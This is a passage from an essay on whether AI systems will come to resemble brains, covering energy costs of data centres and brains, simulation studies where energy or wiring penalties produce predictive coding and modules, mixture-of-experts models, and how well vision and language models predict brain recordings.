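The history of AI forecasts gives some evidence of how far better algorithms can reduce the computation AI needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive, partly by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation a brain performs. Yudkowsky thought the method hopeless, because the amount of computation AGI needs depends on how much its builders know about intelligence. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) finds that Cotra's framework held up better than Yudkowsky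 expected, but that better algorithms had made training about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of 30 per cent a year. At the threefold rate, three years of research reduce the computation needed for the same result 27-fold on unchanged hardware.

This doesn't prove that algorithms will overtake the brain, since they may only be catching up with it. Cannell expects little room for improvement beyond the brain's level, but admits that the case for the brain's efficiency is weaker for software than for hardware. Without a good argument about software, the claim that AI must come to resemble the brain's circuits rests on the assumption that evolution found nearly the best ones.

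Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that the brain's efficiency is informative at all: evolution would have produced an efficient brain whether or not intelligence requires one. Suppose a very simple network ten times the size of a brain would be just as intelligent. Evolution would still have produced the complicated, efficient brain we have, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. Evolution would also have selected against a brain that needed ten times as much experience to learn, because the animal would probably die young.

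This is a good argument against inferring necessity from biology, but it doesn't answer Cannell's economic argument, because engineers might have their own reasons to save energy. Kokotajlo's favourite precedent suggests that these reasons can be weak. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and couldn't get enough if they had to find food as birds do, but people started flying at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Lack of power had held flight back, and once engineers had enough, they could waste some.

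Vaniver, an early commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, made a similar point by noting that efficiency is always output divided by something. Birds do very well on miles per calorie, but airlines can buy jet fuel cheaply, and passengers crossing the Atlantic care more about how long the trip takes. On this view, the whole value of AI might come from greater output per unit of something other than the watts that mattered to our ancestors.

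### A cost or a deciding constraint

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* suggests that about 1,000 GPUs could hold one network the size of a brain and run 1,000 copies of it. Each copy would use roughly one kilowatt, 100 times a brain's power. Yet Cannell estimates that electricity and cooling would cost only about $2,000 a year per copy, and renting the hardware up to $20,000. A person doing skilled work costs far more than either.

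Several critics concluded that energy wouldn't shape early AGI much. In an exchange with Cannell, Kokotajlo guessed that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so designers would accept using more of it in return for speed or cheaper manufacture. He also pointed out that AGI means software that can do what people do, however much energy it uses. An AGI could be impractical because it used too much of any resource, but that doesn't mean designers will build AI around saving that resource.

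Cannell accepted that energy is probably not a tight constraint on the first AGI, but expected it to become one later. Chip-makers have long reduced the energy computation takes by shrinking transistors. As this stops working, ordinary GPUs will stop improving, and Cannell thinks only neuromorphic designs can go much further and will then outcompete the rest. Kokotajlo said he would not have objected if the original post had put it this way. But the prediction they could nearly agree on is about what happens after AGI, by which time optimisation for general intelligence would already have succeeded on hardware that isn't much like a brain.

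Every computer uses energy, but energy decides a system's design only if a different design would do better with unlimited energy. This is certainly true of animals, since natural selection could have favoured much larger or faster brains if food and cooling had been unlimited. If electricity were free for data centres, engineers would run AI chips hotter and build larger models, but they would quite likely still use the same kinds of chips and networks.

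### Electricity in 2025 and 2026

Recent prices support the critics on cost. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Spread over five years, the lower figure is $10 billion a year. A gigawatt of electricity for a year, at $80 per megawatt-hour, costs about $0.7 billion. Electricity is therefore less than 7 per cent of the combined yearly cost, and halving the electricity bill would save less than a small fall in chip prices would.

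AI assistants also use little energy per answer. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, which a 10-watt brain uses in about a minute and a half. A person would need longer than that to do what many prompts request. The figure excludes training energy, and AI agents use far more on long tasks. Still, it suggests that a machine can approach the brain's energy efficiency per task even while its hardware remains far less efficient per operation.

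Even a heavy user of AI might have little reason to care about energy. Suppose a company spends $2,400 a day on AI for one researcher, and 5 per cent of this, $120, goes on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That buys 1,200 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 50 kilowatts, or the power of 5,000 brains. A more energy-efficient chip might save part of the $120, but a model that made somewhat better use of the researcher's day could easily be worth more.

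However, power may be scarce even where it is cheap, and this is the best recent evidence for Cannell's view. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked power and buildings ready for them. That year the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. If a company can't get a bigger grid connection, a chip that does twice as much with each watt lets it sell twice as much computation, which is worth far more than the money saved on electricity.

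Companies have responded to this pressure partly by making AI more like the brain. Chips now do much of their arithmetic with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, stacks of memory sit beside the processor, and many large models activate only a fraction of their connections for each word. Other responses, such as putting gas turbines next to the data centre, have no counterpart in biology.

One of the most effective ways to save energy is to run many copies of the same network together. Cannell's 300 kilowatts was the power needed to fetch all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network for a single user. A data centre can fetch them once and apply them to a thousand users' requests together, which reduces the power to 300 watts per user. Engineers can therefore avoid most of the energy use that made neuromorphic hardware look necessary, and they do it in a way that organisms can't, because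 a brain can't share its synapses with other brains.

Cannell objects that the thousand copies would all be the same mind. If customers wanted agents that each learned different things throughout their lives, the agents' connection strengths would diverge and would be harder to share. Engineers can partly get around this by giving each copy a small set of private adjustments to a large shared network. It is less clear whether that is enough for an agent that keeps learning for years. If it isn't, the case for synapse-like memory becomes stronger.

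Neuromorphic chips have not displaced GPUs for the largest models. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, simulates 1.15 billion neurons with 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Enough of these machines to reach 10¹⁴ synapses would draw about two megawatts, although they could run faster than a brain. A brain-like layout evidently doesn't ensure a brain's efficiency. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip from 2023 that keeps all its memory beside its processing circuits, classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar technology. But IBM's engineers took inspiration from the brain, so even if such chips replace GPUs, part of their resemblance to the brain will come from that inspiration rather than from convergence.

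Analogue chips might save more energy, but no two behave exactly alike, so a network trained on one may not work on another. Geoffrey Hinton calls computation that is tied to its hardware in this way "mortal computation". A company that adopted it would lose the ability to copy trained networks easily, which is a large part of what makes AI cheap to deploy.

Energy matters more in a household robot than in a data centre, because the robot has to carry its own power supply and can't share a computer with a thousand others without a fast and reliable connection. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, can draw 130 watts. At that rate it would empty a two-kilowatt-hour battery in about 15 hours, even if the robot never moved. Energy could well decide the design of a robot's computer, but the result might be a small network on an efficient digital chip rather than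 anything like a brain.

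## What networks develop when energy or wiring has a cost

AI developers may feel little pressure to save energy, but researchers can add that pressure to a simulation. They train a small network with a penalty for using energy or for having connections, then look for features of brains that nobody built in. These experiments are the most direct test of the middle claim, that each demand pushes separate designs toward the features living things have. Most have looked for prediction or modularity.

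### Prediction

According to predictive coding theory, some neurons in the brain predict the incoming signal and suppress it, while others pass on mainly the prediction errors. Modellers usually wire such a circuit by hand. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) asked whether the circuit would appear by itself in a network that only had to save energy.

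The network was recurrent, meaning that its 784 units sent signals to one another and so kept some trace of earlier input. There was one unit for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit. The digits came in numerical order from a random starting point, with zero after nine, so the network could predict the next digit but not its handwriting. Each pixel fed its own unit through a fixed connection. Training could change only the connections between units, so the network couldn't save energy by ignoring the images.

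The total input to the units at time *t* is

*a*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *W* *h*(*t* − 1)

where *x* is the image, *h* is the units' output one step earlier and *W* holds the strengths of the connections between them. A unit's output equals its total input if that is positive, and is otherwise zero. Training minimised the average absolute value of *a*, and the network had no other task.

A network trained to minimise its output can silence its units with very strong inhibitory connections, but in a brain those synapses would use a lot of energy themselves. Ali and colleagues therefore measured energy use as one-third activity and two-thirds transmission across synapses, since synapses account for the larger share in the mammalian cortex. Networks that minimised total input used less energy on this measure than networks that minimised output, even when the researchers varied the weight on activity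 from zero to ten times its original value.

After training, the signals that the units sent one another looked like a negative of the next digit, and it became sharper as the sequence went on. About 17 units seemed to make the predictions, most of them at the edges of the image, where pixels are nearly always black. These units' total input stayed away from zero at the end of a sequence, which training should have prevented unless it helped save energy elsewhere. About 550 other units responded differently when a digit appeared out of order, as units that signal errors should.

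The team then disabled the prediction units. The network still suppressed part of its input from the second image onwards, but it did not improve with further images, and its prediction stayed close to a median of all the digits. It could no longer gather evidence over time. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference. The quick, rough suppression evidently came from connections among the error units, and the slower, more accurate suppression came from the prediction units. A network of 3,072 units given colour photographs behaved in much the same way, although it had only about two prediction units.

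The network's ability to predict is less surprising than it looks. Total input is lowest when the network's internal signal exactly cancels the next image, so minimising it is almost the same as training the network to predict the image. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the objective does not require separate units for prediction and error. That seems right, and it makes the division of labour between units the main finding.

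A more serious problem is that two networks can save similar amounts of energy in different ways, only one of which looks like predictive coding. The comparison networks that minimised only their output had lower activity, but their inhibition was imprecise and did not improve during a sequence. When the researchers also penalised strong connections, these networks came close to the original ones in total energy use, but they still relied on broad inhibition instead of sharp predictions.

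### Spikes and eye movements

Later experiments used more realistic networks. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using artificial neurons that emit brief spikes. Each neuron had two compartments, one receiving signals from the layer below and the other from the layer above. In half of the networks, training also penalised the difference in voltage between the compartments. The penalty raised the error rate from 1.83 to 2.41 per cent, but the neurons spiked less and had weaker connections.

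The team then fixed each network's output at a digit, such as "3", without showing it an image. In the network with the energy penalty, they could reconstruct a recognisable 3 from the inner layers' activity. In the network without it, the activity was indistinguishable between digits. The energy penalty also made neurons respond more strongly to a mismatch between the fixed output and a real image.

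Here too the penalty comes close to rewarding prediction directly, because the voltage difference measures how far the signals from above and below disagree. But Zhang, Chitic and Bohté found no separate prediction and error neurons, and their network's layers exchanged predictions rather than errors, so it doesn't do predictive coding if that means passing on mainly the errors. Saving energy led both teams' networks to predict, but their internal organisation differed.

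Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) got a less obvious result in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*. People's eyes jump to a new place about three times a second, and the brain seems to anticipate what they will land on. The researchers showed a network seven patches of a photograph, in an order a person might view them, and gave it the direction and distance of each upcoming jump. As in Ali's experiment, they trained the network only to minimise total input.

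The network learned to suppress the patch that was about to appear, even in photographs it had not been trained on. It did this by adding up the jumps to track its position in the photograph. A linear formula could recover that position accurately from the network's activity (*R*² was 0.91 horizontally and 0.93 vertically, where 1 is perfect). Nobody had given the network these positions, and the energy penalty did not include them.

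A few units carried most of this information. When the researchers disabled 22 of the 4,096, the correlation between the network's internal signal and the ideal suppression of the next patch fell from 0.46 to 0.05, and the network suppressed the current patch instead of the next one. Networks that learned to recognise objects, or to represent a scene consistently from one glance to the next, used more energy and did not develop the position code.

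Of the three results, this one best supports the middle claim, because a simple cost produced a mechanism that is more than a restatement of the cost. But this network, like Ali's, could not reduce its input, so it could only cancel it. An animal can reduce its input by shutting its eyes, and an engineer can save a robot energy by lowering its camera's frame rate.

### Modules

Connections also require energy, space and material, and penalising them tends to produce modules. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed this with simulated evolution. The networks had eight inputs, like a retina of eight pixels, and had to detect whether particular patterns were present on both the left and the right. In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured only accuracy. In the other set, it also favoured short connections, but only in a quarter of selection decisions.

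Researchers measure modularity with *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside the groups a network is divided into with the number expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, the median *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The network had split into separate modules for the left and right inputs in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The median network scored 100 per cent with the cost and 98 per cent without it.

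Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every level of modularity and found perfect ones at almost every level, including many that were not modular. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so adding that cost favoured them over other designs that worked equally well. This supports the premise that each added demand can narrow the set of workable designs.

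Modules also helped the networks adapt. The researchers took networks that had mastered the task and changed the question from "both sides" to "either side". Networks with the connection cost typically needed 3 generations to master the new question, and those without it needed 65. The reverse change typically took 12 generations with the cost and 222.5 without it. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a connection cost also produced networks with larger modules made of smaller ones. Without the cost, networks didn't become hierarchical even when the task was.

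Populations also evolve modules without a connection cost if their goals keep changing but always combine the same subproblems. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, selected networks purely for how well they predicted a chaotic system, and their modularity still settled in a narrow range while their connection cost fell. Evolution could change only five overall settings there, such as network size, so it couldn't shape particular modules. Still, finding modules in an AI system would not show that a shortage of energy had produced them.

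### Distance

A brain's connections also have to fit inside a skull, and long ones take up more space. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023), Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues gave each unit in their recurrent networks a position in three-dimensional space, then penalised long connections while the networks learned a simple task.

Many of the same researchers describe the method in detail in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024). They placed 100 units on a grid of 5 × 5 × 4. The network saw a goal in one of four corners, waited, saw two possible moves and had to choose the one that led closer to the goal. Training minimised

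*L* = *L*(task) + *γ* Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ| *D*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ

where *L*(task) is the error on the task, *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*, *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and *γ* sets the size of the penalty. *C*ᵢⱼ, the communicability, is high if many direct and indirect routes already link the two units. A connection therefore costs most if it is strong, long and largely redundant. The main control group had a penalty on connection strength alone. Two others kept either the distance or the communicability.

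Achterberg and colleagues found that the networks developed modular, small-world wiring. In a small-world network, neighbours form dense clusters, and a few connections between distant clusters let a signal get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Brains are also wired this way. Units with similar functions ended up near one another, and single units responded to mixtures of the task's variables, as many neurons in the primate cortex do.

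Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks in each group and analysed those that chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Both groups became more modular as they learned, but the spatial networks, which had the distance penalty, became more so. The spatial networks also concentrated their strength in fewer connections, and their modular wiring varied less from one network to another. The same differences appeared in spiking networks that recognised spoken digits, so they don't depend on one task or one kind of artificial neuron.

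Some modularity comes from the tasks. Liu, Khona and colleagues, in *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, note that recurrent networks that learn many tasks already form groups of units with a shared function, but the members of each group are scattered. When training favoured short connections, the members of each group also ended up close together. A brain needs this spatial grouping because its signals travel along physical fibres, whereas a unit's position in a simulation has no effect unless the researchers penalise distance.

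The mixed responses in Achterberg's networks are harder to explain as a general result of saving energy. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that an energy cost and non-negative firing rates should together favour neurons that each represent one variable.

To see why, suppose two neurons have to represent two independent variables that each range from −1 to 1. If each neuron represents one variable, it needs a baseline rate of 1 to avoid going below zero, and the average rates add up to 2. If one neuron represents the variables' sum and the other their difference, both divided by √2 to keep the signals equally strong, each needs a baseline of about 1.41, and the total rises to about 2.83. Mixing the variables thus takes about 40 per cent more activity. But if the two variables are never extreme at once, mixed neurons may need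 no more activity than specialised ones.

Achterberg's penalty applied to connections, not firing, which might explain the mixed responses. "Energy efficiency" doesn't predict what single units will do unless the cost and the task are specified. Whittington and Dorrell are still optimistic that a few simple constraints explain much of how brains compute, though they admit this is "a long way from substantiated".

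### Does a wiring cost improve performance?

Penalising long connections may make networks better at their tasks, which would give engineers a reason to do it even when electricity is cheap. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea. The researchers placed 131 units on a circle, allowed fewer than 10 per cent of possible connections, and penalised long ones. Four types of recurrent network did better on three recognition tasks with the penalty than without it. In the type they studied most closely, modularity was highest at about the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy, and a stronger penalty reduced both. Some networks also reproduced the distribution of connection lengths in the nervous systems of a roundworm and a sea squirt.

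In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), by contrast, modularity kept rising as the distance penalty increased. The peak that Zhang, Moore and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their networks.

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) had more mixed results in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*. They trained networks of 100 units to remember a stimulus and respond when it reappeared. Networks with no spatial constraints reached 92 per cent accuracy. A second group, in which input could enter only through units that stood for the visual cortex and answers could leave only through units that stood for the association cortex, reached 74 per cent. A third group had the same restrictions and a penalty based on real distances between brain regions. It reached 76 per cent and learned nearly twice as fast as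 the second group, but still much more slowly than the unconstrained networks.

The distance penalty sped up learning, but the team tested it only in networks whose inputs and outputs were already restricted. Small-world wiring is efficient when long connections use more resources. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) cautions that imposing such wiring on a network with no limit on wiring adds a constraint without the pressure to save wiring that would make it useful.

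The activity of the networks with real brain distances also predicted brain scans of people doing a different memory task, while the activity of the other two groups did no better than random patterns. When Beyh and colleagues rearranged the positions but kept neighbouring units similar, the networks still predicted the scans, but less well. The distances are therefore worth including in a model of the brain, although the unconstrained network is the better choice if only the highest score matters.

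Even networks with costs taken from the same brain can end up with different wiring. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of network, many of which used measurements of nearly 12,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Two of the best had the same neuron positions and starting connections, and differed only in the formula for communicability. One became small-world and strongly modular, with a *Q* of about 0.4 to 0.5, and scored 91.7, 86.5 and 94.8 per cent on three tasks. The other developed much weaker modules and no clear small-world structure, but scored 98.5, 88.0 and 95.1 per cent on the same tasks.

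Shakiba and colleagues conclude that features of the cortex push networks toward several different layouts, which counts against the claim that physical costs lead to one kind of organisation. The largest improvement in their study also came from setting the initial connections based on the mouse's brain activity, which is copying rather than convergence.

### Costs that chips share with brains

All these networks ran on ordinary computers, where energy use and wiring length were only numbers in a formula. Training reduced the networks' simulated energy use but hardly affected the electricity they needed. A computer simulating Ali's network performs much the same multiplications whether the units are active or silent, and a "long" connection in Achterberg's network takes no more electricity than a short one.

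The researchers also took the costs from brains and then looked for features they knew from brains. Those features could have failed to appear, so the method isn't circular, but it gave the researchers some freedom to choose a penalty that produced them. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* notes that modules appeared in earlier studies only after researchers had added a special penalty or optimisation technique, and says it is still an open question whether modules can emerge from natural, low-level principles alone.

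The experiments show that similar constraints on energy or wiring can produce similar features in very different systems. Whether AI will develop these features therefore depends on which constraints its hardware shares with living tissue.

| Cost | In a brain | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a signal further | A longer fibre takes more space, material and energy | Moving data from distant memory or between servers takes more energy and time |
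| Being active | Each spike uses energy, so silence saves it | Processing a zero usually takes as long as processing any other number, unless the chip can skip a whole block of them |
| Keeping a connection | Each synapse needs space and upkeep | Each connection needs memory, but many users can share one copy |
| Linking two distant units | A fibre has to grow between them | Software can link any two units without a new wire |

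The energy used to move data is the closest match. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took more than 600 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers took about 4. Engineers place memory beside the processor and group together chips that exchange a lot of data. Clune and colleagues mention another research group's finding that a connection cost led to modules in computer chip design.

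But this affects the layout of the machine more than the layout of the network it runs. GPUs work best on large, dense blocks of numbers, so a network in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next can run faster than one with a few scattered connections. So the hardware can be modular even when the network isn't, whereas in a brain the network and the hardware are the same thing.

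Predictive coding has a clearer parallel in engineering that predates modern AI. In the 1950s engineers who wanted to send speech and television pictures over limited channels had the sender and receiver make the same prediction, so that only the error had to be sent. Video compression still works this way. In 1982 Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues borrowed the engineers' idea to explain how the retina processes images. This is good evidence that predictive coding is favoured in machines as well as in animals when signals take a lot of resources to send. But an AI system will face the same pressure only where sending its signals takes more resources than working out the predictions.

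### Mixture-of-experts models

The nearest industrial equivalent to these experiments may be the mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or about 5.5 per cent, at each step. In most of its layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts.

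This looks a lot like the brain, where most neurons are silent at any moment, and the reason is partly the same. More parameters let a model store more knowledge, but using all of them for every word would take too much computation. DeepSeek's engineers also limited long-distance communication. Links within a server were about three times as fast as links between servers, so they allowed each word to use experts on at most four servers.

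Engineers, however, decided in advance how many experts there would be and how to connect them, so the modules did not emerge from the cost. Training determined only what each expert did. Some of the design may also come from biology. Robert Jacobs and colleagues, who helped develop the idea in 1991, tested an early version on two tasks modelled on the brain's separate pathways for identifying and locating objects.

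The experts in a mixture-of-experts model needn't specialise as brain regions do. Mixtral's developers found no obvious specialisation by subject in their 2023 model. Its router used much the same experts for biology as for philosophy, and seemed to respond more to syntax. Developers also have to stop routers from sending nearly all inputs to a few experts. Although idle neurons save energy, companies want to keep the chips they have paid for busy.

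The likeness weakens further when a data centre serves many people at once. Suppose a chip processes 100 words together, and each word uses eight of 256 experts at random. The chance that no word uses a particular expert is (1 − 8/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the chip reads about 96 per cent of the experts from memory. It does only one thirty-second of the arithmetic that using every expert would take, but it still moves almost all the experts' parameters, and moving them is the burden most like that of a brain's wiring.

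For a single user, the chip would read only eight of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 3 per cent. The parallel with the brain is therefore closer in a robot or a phone than in a data centre. But all the experts still have to fit in the device's memory, so a small machine may do better with a smaller network that uses all its parts.

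## Whether more capable networks become more like brains

The simulated networks became more like brains because researchers penalised them for wasting energy or wiring. Most AI developers reward little except performance, so the case for convergence would be much stronger if performance alone had the same effect. Research on vision around 2014 suggested that it did, but larger studies have since found that the resemblance stops growing, and may shrink, as networks become very accurate.

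### Neural predictivity

Nobody knows which unit in a network should correspond to which neuron in a brain, so researchers can't compare the two one by one. They usually measure neural predictivity instead, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. An experimenter shows the same images to a network and to a monkey or a person, and records how both respond. For each recorded neuron, a computer then looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer of the network that matches the neuron's responses. If *z*(*x*) is the layer's activity for image *x*, the prediction is

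*ŷ*(*x*) = *W* *z*(*x*) + *b*

and the computer chooses the weights *W* and the constant *b* to minimise

Σ (*y*(*x*) − *ŷ*(*x*))² + *α* ‖*W*‖²

where *y*(*x*) is the recorded response. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a layer with thousands of units could fit almost any set of responses, including noise.

The experimenter then keeps the weights fixed and uses them to predict responses to new images. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the recordings, corrected for noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every response exactly. If a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.8, a network that reaches 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.5.

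The experimenter must also choose which layer to use. Trying every layer and reporting the best one gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) avoid this by choosing the layer without looking at the test images.

### The early success in vision

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded neural activity at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of things such as faces, chairs and boats, in many positions and against cluttered backgrounds. The team ran the same images through thousands of small networks.

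Networks that were better at categorising the objects also tended to predict IT better. The correlation between accuracy and predictivity was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks that the team had selected for accuracy without using the brain recordings. The best of these predicted IT as well as networks selected for predictivity itself.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched human accuracy on these tasks. It predicted 48.5 per cent of the variance in IT responses that wasn't due to noise, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model that knew only the category of every image predicted IT less well than their network, so the match involved more than category information. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared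 37 models with human brain scans and monkey recordings, and again the models that performed better were more like IT.

This is evidence for the middle claim, but part of the likeness was there from the start. All the networks that Yamins and colleagues tested were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image and combine the results over several layers. Engineers based this design partly on the visual cortex. Yamins and colleagues concluded that high accuracy and this type of architecture worked together, and that neither was enough alone. Selection for performance therefore made a design partly copied from the visual cortex more like it, but this doesn't show how selection would change a very different design.

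### After human-level accuracy

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, checked whether the trend had lasted. They first looked at Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, more accurate networks predicted monkey IT better, and the best explained about half of the variance. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted it worse.

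Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of published networks on recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of each image. 111 of the networks recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data were related to predictivity among the less accurate networks, but they found no design choice, including size, architecture and training data, that explained the differences in predictivity among the more accurate ones.

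A third comparison suggests that as networks became more accurate, they relied less on the parts of an image that people use. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a photograph that they thought most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The closest match came from a network whose training had included images altered to fool it, and it captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps much less well. They often used background textures or watermarks, which can help identify an object if photographs of it tend to share them.

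The team restored much of the likeness by adding the human maps to the training. Networks trained to name the object and also use the parts people highlighted became better at predicting IT activity, and more human-like in the attacks that fooled them. Networks of this general kind can therefore be closer to the visual system than the most accurate ones are. But the added likeness came from human data, so it doesn't support convergence.

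### A plateau in a larger study

Gokce and colleagues tested how well more than 600 networks predicted brain activity, using eight sets of recordings. The monkey recordings came from electrodes. The human recordings came from fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and from EEG and MEG, which track the brain's electrical activity and the magnetic fields it produces. Predictions improved with the computation, images and parameters used in training, but levelled off for every set of recordings. Adding images helped more than adding parameters.

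Different architectures also became similarly good at predicting brain responses. CORnet-S, a network with loops modelled on the visual system, predicted them fairly well after very little training. Vision transformers started far behind, but with enough training they caught up and sometimes overtook it. Extensive training therefore made up for a less brain-like starting point. The convergence was in the networks' scores, which were still well short of a full account of the brain.

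Gokce and colleagues described the trend with the curve

*S* = *E* − *A* (*X* + 10^*λ*)^(−*α*)

where *S* is predictivity, *X* is the amount of computation, data or parameters, and *E* is the level that *S* approaches as *X* grows. With positive *A* and *α* this curve can flatten but never turn down. It is a reasonable choice for measuring diminishing returns, but it couldn't have captured a decline like the one that Linsley and colleagues found.

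The two studies also differ in other ways.

| | Linsley and colleagues | Gokce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Accuracy on ImageNet | Computation, images or parameters used in training |
| Networks | Published ones, trained in many different ways | Mostly a controlled set, with published ones as a check |
| Recordings | Monkey IT cortex | Several visual areas in monkeys and people |
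| Trend line | Follows the best predictors at each level of accuracy | Fits the whole controlled set |

The two results probably differ mainly because the studies measure progress differently, so both could be correct. Suppose two networks are trained with the same amount of computation, but a better training method makes one of them more accurate and less like the brain. Gokce and colleagues plot networks by training computation, so both would sit at the same horizontal position and the difference would look like scatter around a flat line. Linsley and colleagues plot networks by accuracy, so the more accurate network would sit further right and lower down, as part of a decline.

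A plateau suggests that pressure for performance makes networks more like the brain only up to a point. A decline suggests that engineers are finding better ways of recognising photographs than the one primates use, which would count directly against the premise that few designs meet the demands of intelligence.

Part of the plateau may come from the measurement. Gokce and colleagues got their largest gains by using more brain recordings to fit the weights, so scores based on small datasets must miss some of what a network shares with the brain. This is a good reason not to treat the plateau as a fixed limit. Small datasets are a weaker explanation for a decline, because Linsley and colleagues fitted the more and less accurate networks to the same recordings.

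Behaviour gives a different picture again. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fitted separate curves for predictivity and for whether networks and primates confuse the same objects. With *C* for training computation, in units of 10¹³ operations, they found

- predictivity = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)
- likeness of behaviour = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

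The first curve never gets past 0.48. The second approaches a perfect score, but extremely slowly. Halving its remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation (2^(1/0.06)). If these curves hold, a network could come to make nearly the same mistakes as a primate while its internal activity stayed quite different.

### Language models and brains

Language models seem a better candidate for convergence, because nobody designed them to resemble the parts of the brain that process language. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared them with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. MEG is fast enough to follow the brain's response to a single word.

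The models' early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later responses. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. This figure describes only the order of nine layers, not how similar the models were to brains overall. Models that process text in different ways all showed the same order, but untrained ones didn't. In the Pythia models, which differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion, with little gain among the largest. It also rose when the models could use more of the preceding text.

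The order may be similar because any system that builds meaning from words has to identify the words first. But models that read the following words as well as the preceding ones followed the order of brain activity much less closely than models that read only the preceding words, though they matched the activity about as well overall. Processing words in the sequence a listener hears them may therefore contribute to the similarity.

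Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, looked for the size at which language models stop getting better at predicting brain activity. They tested three families of models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on fMRI scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with about 3 billion parameters predicted the scans as well as much larger ones, while models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which used scans of 112 listeners across three languages, likewise reports no consistent gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

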